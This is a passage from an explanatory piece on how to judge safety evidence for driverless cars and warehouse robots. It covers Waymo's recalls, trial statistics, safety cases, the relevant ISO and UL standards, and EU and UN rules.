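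An encounter also has to include whatever set off the original failure. Part of the defect in the June recall was the priority the software gave to avoiding other hazards. Testers would need closures where, for example, a slow truck or debris in the open lane gives the software a reason to steer towards the cones. Three hundred closures with no other hazard nearby would not test this part of the defect. A test of the school-bus fix needs cases where the car appears to be in the bus's way, and a test of the hand-signal fix needs cases where a vehicle hides the officer.

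The traffic break on Interstate 280 was another kind of trigger. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Even if the car had handled a great many construction closures correctly, that would have been little evidence of what it would do behind a line of patrol cars on an open freeway.

Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and highway agencies schedule many closures in advance, so the company can send test cars to closures instead of waiting to come across them. If 20 cars each visited three different closures a night, with no two cars at the same one, they would reach 300 in five nights. If a specialist took over to keep a car out of a closed lane, the testers would have to count that as a failure unless they could show that the car would have stayed out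 by itself.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo installed its school-bus fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. In early December, its chief safety officer said in a statement to KSAT, a Texas television station, that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week in Austin, two school weeks without one would happen by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so they would be reasonable evidence that the fix had had some effect. It would take 20 such weeks to show that the fix had removed 90 per cent of the violations, and 200, or more than five school years, to show that it had removed 99 per cent. Holidays don't count, because there are no school buses to pass. When Waymo made its claim, less than three weeks had passed since the fix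 was complete, including Thanksgiving. The Austin record alone could not have supported a precise comparison with human drivers, though Waymo may have had evidence from simulation or other cities.

The violations continued. NTSB investigators are examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and have since added one on 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that children were boarding at the time. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

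The January case may have had a different cause from the earlier ones. The car was the first to stop for the bus and then asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals, according to the preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). It then passed the bus illegally. Waymo had said that in the original fault, the car wrongly judged that it was blocking the bus. A fix for that judgement could work as intended and still leave cars illegally passing buses after consulting a remote worker.

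In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

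Waymo's reply is better evidence than its claim of the previous December. If Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks in that period, the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. Having none would suggest that the rate has fallen by at least 90 per cent. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, so the true number may be higher. Starting a new count in March is also reasonable only if Waymo changed its software or remote procedures then. Otherwise, the violations in January and March belong in the same record as the months that followed.

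### Changing where the robot works

A company can also respond to a fault by restricting the operating domain instead of changing the controller. Waymo did this after 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but only slowed the car. The flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

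NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's recall of 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It made these changes on the day of the incident and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

A restriction like this leaves the controller unchanged, so evidence about how it behaves in dry weather still applies. But the safety claim now depends on whether the maps and weather controls keep the cars out of floods, which Waymo has to test separately. In May it paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

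Moving the same controller to a new place has the opposite effect. Suppose a person was within two metres of the warehouse robot in only 1,000 of its million trials, but a new customer's staff will be that close in one task in ten. Close tasks become a hundred times as common, which, as before, raises the limit on the failure rate from three in a million to 300 in a million.

The company doesn't have to repeat all million trials for this customer. Another 99,000 clean trials with a dummy within two metres would bring the limit back to three in a million, provided they represent how people at the new site stand, kneel and move. The company could also keep the robots out of the busy aisles, but it would then have to show that the barrier or timetable keeps the robots and staff apart.

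## Judging the evidence for deployment

Suppose the warehouse company has finished its trials, simulations and fallback demonstrations, and asks an outside assessor to approve the robot for work among customers' staff. The assessor can't decide from the test reports alone, because each covers a different part of the problem and depends on different assumptions. The company therefore has to submit a safety case that explains how the reports together support its claim that the robot is safe for this work.

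### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim that could be false, such as that the robot will have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones or replaces it with one that is easier to check. The smallest claims rest on evidence, such as a test report. The case also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would undo a claim if true.

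*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through such a case for an AI coding agent. It also includes warrants, which state what each step of the argument depends on. For the warehouse company, one warrant would be that the test building resembles the customers' buildings. A warrant like this is easy to leave unwritten because it seems obvious.

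The coding-agent case was written for a decision about funding further work. Its top claim is only that a case for deployment could be made once certain controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is safe to deploy. An assessor should read the top claim first, because an argument for a supervised pilot can look much like an argument for a full launch.

Doubts are useful only if they are specific. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a language model reviewed a safety case for Baidu's Apollo driving system and flagged two separate claims that relied on the same testing logs, because the logs might not cover both design and operation. This is a reasonable concern, but it could be raised about almost any log. An assessor learns more from a doubt such as "no trial included a person kneeling on a wet floor", because the company can check it and act on it.

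A safety case can also merely document a conclusion that everybody has already reached. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had relied on that record instead of searching for hazards.

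### A short case for the warehouse robot

The company's first draft might look like this:

A developer might claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a robot will fail dangerously at most once per million hours. The evidence is a million one-minute trials with no dangerous failures. The developer lists no doubts and argues that the trials represent real use, so they show how often the robot will fail. The evidence is too weak to support this step.

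Even if the trials represent real use perfectly, they can't rule out a rate of one dangerous failure in about 5,600 hours, which is 180 times the claimed rate. The assessor should reject this draft even if they find no fault in the robot.

A better draft uses the fallback. It argues that dangerous failures will be rare enough if the robot seldom needs the fallback and the fallback nearly always works:

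| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robots work only in the stated conditions | Site surveys; light and moisture sensors in the aisles | A spill between two sensors goes unnoticed |
| 2. The robot needs its fallback at most once per 1,000 hours | No more than eight demands in a million trials | Customers' staff work closer to the robots than the testers did |
| 3. The robot detects the danger and stops safely in at least 999 of 1,000 demands | 3,700 staged demonstrations without a failure | A wet floor may both cause the demand and defeat the brakes |
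| 4. Unnecessary stops injure nobody | Records of every stop in the trials | Few of these stops happened with a person beside a raised box |
| 5. The robots run the software that the company tested | Version records; comparisons of commands after each update | Small differences in commands may grow during a task |

Only the second claim now takes its figure from the million trials, and there are enough of them to support it.

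The numbers in the table give at least 97.5 per cent confidence in each of claims 2 and 3. Together, those two claims use up the 5 per cent of doubt that the company allowed, leaving none for the other three. If the five claims shared the 5 per cent equally, each would need 99 per cent confidence. To reach that for claims 2 and 3, the company would need about 4,600 demonstrations and no more than seven demands, which is feasible.

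The other claims are harder to judge because counting trials doesn't produce a figure for them. An engineer may feel 99 per cent sure that an unnecessary stop will hurt nobody, but no calculation supports that figure. The National Academies describe a similar gap in the first claim. If a learned detector decides whether the robot is still within its operating domain, its measured error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the ways the robot will actually leave that domain. Nobody can check this before deployment. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound, though a weak one if the teams share the same background.

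The assessor can also approve a smaller deployment. Ten robots doing 200 tasks a day would complete 60,000 tasks in a month. If the site matches the test building, the million trials show that the chance of any dangerous failure in that month is at most about one in six. That is too high for people to work beside the robots, but the assessor could approve a pilot with barriers between the robots and people. The company would have to stage intrusions with a dummy, because the pilot would otherwise reveal little about how the robots behave near people.

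### Known and unknown dangers

Many safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, because the design or the performance of a component was inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with warehouse examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
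|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a worker standing in good light | Area 2: a worker ahead on a wet floor, where the carrier can't stop in time |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untried situation that the robot would handle well | Area 3: an untried situation in which the robot would hurt someone |

Developers have to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, they identify the conditions that trigger a hazard, change the design or restrict its use, and test the result. For area 3, they look for surprises through varied and random testing, and move whatever they find into one of the known areas. They also have to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, which the standard leaves to them, and how much testing would show that they have reached it.

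Nobody can measure area 3 directly. In the warehouse example, the Good-Turing estimate put the chance of a new combination at 0.5 per cent per task, but this estimate covers areas 3 and 4 together and can't separate them.

It also matters who knows about a scenario. Uber's test operators knew that people sometimes crossed in the middle of a block, but the software had no provision for it. A developer's area 2 can look small on paper only because the people who see the hazards don't talk to the people who write the safety case. An assessor should therefore interview operators and warehouse staff as well as engineers.

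### What the standards ask of a learned component

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a set of tests or a passing score. The developer must argue that its testing is sufficient, and someone independent must assess the argument.

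UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. If the warehouse robots need the fallback once per 1,000 hours, the full fleet should record about 33 demands a day. If it records 60 a day for a week, claim 2 is wrong and the company has to act, even if nobody has been hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the whole vehicle, and to manage the training and test data as carefully as a design. They also have to analyse the component's errors, build an assurance argument and keep monitoring after release. The specification doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

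In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers fill in a standard argument pattern with their own evidence, and the completed arguments form part of the safety case.

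A million trials would normally be presented as verification evidence. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* asks for evidence from every defined operating scenario and requires developers to keep test data separate from training data. It also warns that developers may struggle to specify and check their assumptions about the robot's surroundings. A team can follow this guidance faithfully and still miss the kneeling worker if no defined scenario includes one.

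These documents make it harder to hide a weak argument, but none of them can specify how many trials are enough, because that depends on the claim.

### Standards for arms and for robots that can fall

ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished application, including its grippers, fences and layout. The 2025 edition states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It also incorporates ISO's previously separate material on people and robots sharing a workspace, including limits on contact force and pressure.

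The standard has no separate method for validating a learned controller. It relies on protective functions that work whatever the controller does, such as limiting the arm's speed or stopping it when somebody comes close. This suits an arm with a learned policy quite well, as long as those functions contain no machine learning and stopping the arm makes it safe.

Stopping a two-legged robot doesn't make it safe, because it may fall over without power. ISO is therefore developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with this risk, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ZDNet Korea reports that the project received formal approval in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

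Some manufacturers don't intend to wait for the standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their barriers within 18 months, by about April 2028. An assessor who has to judge one before the standard appears can ask for direct evidence about falls, such as the results of cutting the robot's power at random moments.

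### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess the safety of most machines themselves, but must use an outside body for six categories. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". They cover components of this kind sold separately and machines with such systems built in.

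The regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", according to Cristal Standards (2025), a firm that writes about standards. An engineer might take the term to mean a system that continues to learn after it has been sold, which would exclude a network whose parameters no longer change. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* reads it as covering AI-based safety systems in general. A company with a trained but unchanging person detector would therefore be wise to prepare for outside assessment.

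The phrase "ensuring safety functions" matters just as much. If the warehouse robot uses a learned camera network to stop for people, that network performs a safety function. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and the learned controller only moves boxes, the two categories probably don't apply, even though the controller creates the danger. This is sensible if the scanner catches every dangerous movement. If it doesn't, the riskiest component may avoid assessment by an outside body, so the assessor should look closely at claim 3.

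The European Union changed the rules again in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Machines with high-risk AI would otherwise have had to meet the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and reporting of serious incidents.

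Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers will therefore have to meet the general safety requirements without these additions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI exist yet, though manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards once they are available. During this period, an outside body might have to assess a learned person detector with little agreed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing.

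*Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, gives the UK government's view that relatively few machinery products currently meet the rules' high-risk threshold. To meet it, a machine must use AI as a safety component, or in a way that could endanger people if it failed, and must also belong to a category that can require outside assessment. A robot with a learned controller could meet the first condition but fall outside the rules because it doesn't meet the second.

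### The UN rules on automated driving

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and a data recorder.

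The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China approved the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules would not automatically change American law, even with US support.

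Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News gave an expected date roughly a month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP he expected January 2027. A manufacturer should check the date for its own market and agreement.

Sidley describes the safety case as the centre of the draft. The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical performance threshold. The assessor's judgement is therefore very important, especially under the 1958 agreement, where other countries will accept the result.

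The comparison with a competent driver also leaves room for judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance shortly before the vote that would have manufacturers explain how they determined a competent driver's level of performance and how they accounted for national differences. If manufacturers choose the benchmark themselves, they have an incentive to choose an easy one.

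The working group plans to finish drafting further amendments to the rules by January 2029, and the GlobalAutoRegs agenda for a December 2026 meeting includes end-to-end systems and the provisions on safety cases. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Is a better average enough?

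The assessor may find that a robot hurts fewer people than the humans it replaces but repeats a dangerous behavior that its developer hasn't fixed. People who work on driverless cars disagree about what to do in that case.

One side argues for deployment because human drivers go on injuring people while a safer system waits for approval. Those people are hurt as badly as the victims of a software fault, although nobody can name them in advance. Waymo (2026) estimated in March that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a six-month pause would lead to about 23 more such crashes. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the choice and found that introducing driverless cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios than waiting until the cars were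 almost perfect.

This side can add that no human driver would pass a test that required eliminating every known hazard. People drive drunk, fall asleep at the wheel and look at their phones, and everybody knows they will keep doing so. If rare problems on the road follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a developer may never run out of hazards to fix, so requiring all of them to be fixed first could delay deployment forever.

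The other side replies that a company has a duty to deal with any danger it knows about, however good its other results are. Airbags saved far more people than Takata's faulty inflators killed, but American regulators still made carmakers recall tens of millions of the inflators. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety has to include meeting legal and ethical constraints as well as reducing overall risk.

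Lowering the average risk can also shift risk from one group to another. A road worker or a child getting off a school bus didn't choose to share the road with a driverless car and may never ride in one. It's hard to justify the extra risk to them by saying that passengers elsewhere are safer.

Often the assessor can restrict the system instead of approving or banning it, but the two sides may still disagree. Consider a city where human drivers injure 100 people a year, and suppose that 3 per cent of all driving passes road works. In the last column, human drivers do that 3 per cent:

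| Injured per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars everywhere | Driverless cars kept away from road works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road workers | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 99 | 17 | 19.5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20.5 |

With or without the restriction, using driverless cars is far better than relying on human drivers alone. The restriction returns road workers' risk to its old level but causes about one extra injury every two years overall. Someone who cares only about the total would reject it, while someone who objects to tripling the risk to road workers would accept it. More crash data could not settle their disagreement.

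Data can still show whether a real case resembles this one. The argument from averages requires injury rates for both groups over the same kind of driving, with enough crashes to rule out luck. It also requires evidence that driverless trips replace human driving, because a trip that replaces a train journey prevents hardly any crashes. The objection about known hazards requires evidence of how often the system encounters the hazard, how often it handles it wrongly, who is put at risk, and whether the problem returns after a fix. California barred Waymo from freeways because a particular hazard had come back, even though Waymo's crash record was much better than that of human drivers.

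The UN rules require that a system compare well with a human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, and an assessor can sensibly require both too. Strong average performance should be necessary for a wide launch. If a known hazard recurs, deployment should be restricted until the developer shows that the fix works, unless the restriction would cause many more injuries. For the case in the table, the downside of protecting the road workers is small enough that the restriction seems right.

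The warehouse company can't yet rely on either argument. Suppose that people who move boxes by hand suffer 25 injuries per million hours, mostly from lifting. If every dangerous failure counts as an injury and the robot works as fast as a person, the company would need 120,000 failure-free hours, or 7.2 million trials, to show that its robot does no worse. That is a twenty-fifth of what the company would need to meet its own target, but seven times what it has. The robot would also shift some of the risk from the people doing the lifting to anyone who walks past and could be hit by a swinging box.

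### What each kind of evidence is worth

An assessor will often receive several kinds of evidence at once, starting with an impressive video. Koetsier warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions and nothing about the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. Other evidence has its own typical weakness:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | How it usually misleads |
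|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration or video | The robot can do the task | The developer didn't choose the best of many attempts | Viewers mistake ideal conditions for ordinary ones |
| Task success rate | The robot is useful | Dangerous runs count as failures | A completed task hides a near miss |
| Tests of separate components | Each component meets its own requirement | The requirements together make the whole robot safe | Components that pass alone fail together |
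| Mathematical proof | Certain failures can't happen in the model | The model matches the real robot and building | Readers forget a condition, such as a dry floor |
| Covering arrays and scripted scenarios | The robot coped with the listed combinations | Testers listed the factors that matter | A complete checklist looks like complete coverage |
| Failure-free random trials | An upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/N | Trials are independent, match real use and involve the same software | "We saw none" turns into "there are none" |
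| Search for failures in simulation | The robot can fail in particular ways | The simulator gets the important physics right | A search that finds nothing looks like proof of safety |
| Failure rate from simulation | An estimate of how often the robot fails | The simulator and the assumed conditions are accurate, and the search covers every important kind of failure | A small calculated error hides a missed kind of failure |
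| Tests of a run-time monitor | The monitor catches a certain share of known failures | New failures resemble the tested ones | A limit on false alarms passes for a limit on missed failures |
| Fallback demonstrations | The fallback works on most demands | Staged demands resemble real ones | The cause of a real demand also defeats the fallback |
| Comparison with people's injury record | The robot causes fewer injuries overall | The benchmark is fair and the robot replaces human work | A good average hides a recurring hazard |
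| Clean record after a fix | The fix has reduced the problem | The robot has met the original trigger often enough | Miles or weeks accumulate with few real encounters |
| Certificate of conformity | Named functions or processes meet a standard | The standard covers the component that creates the danger | Buyers take a rating for the stop function as a rating for the robot |
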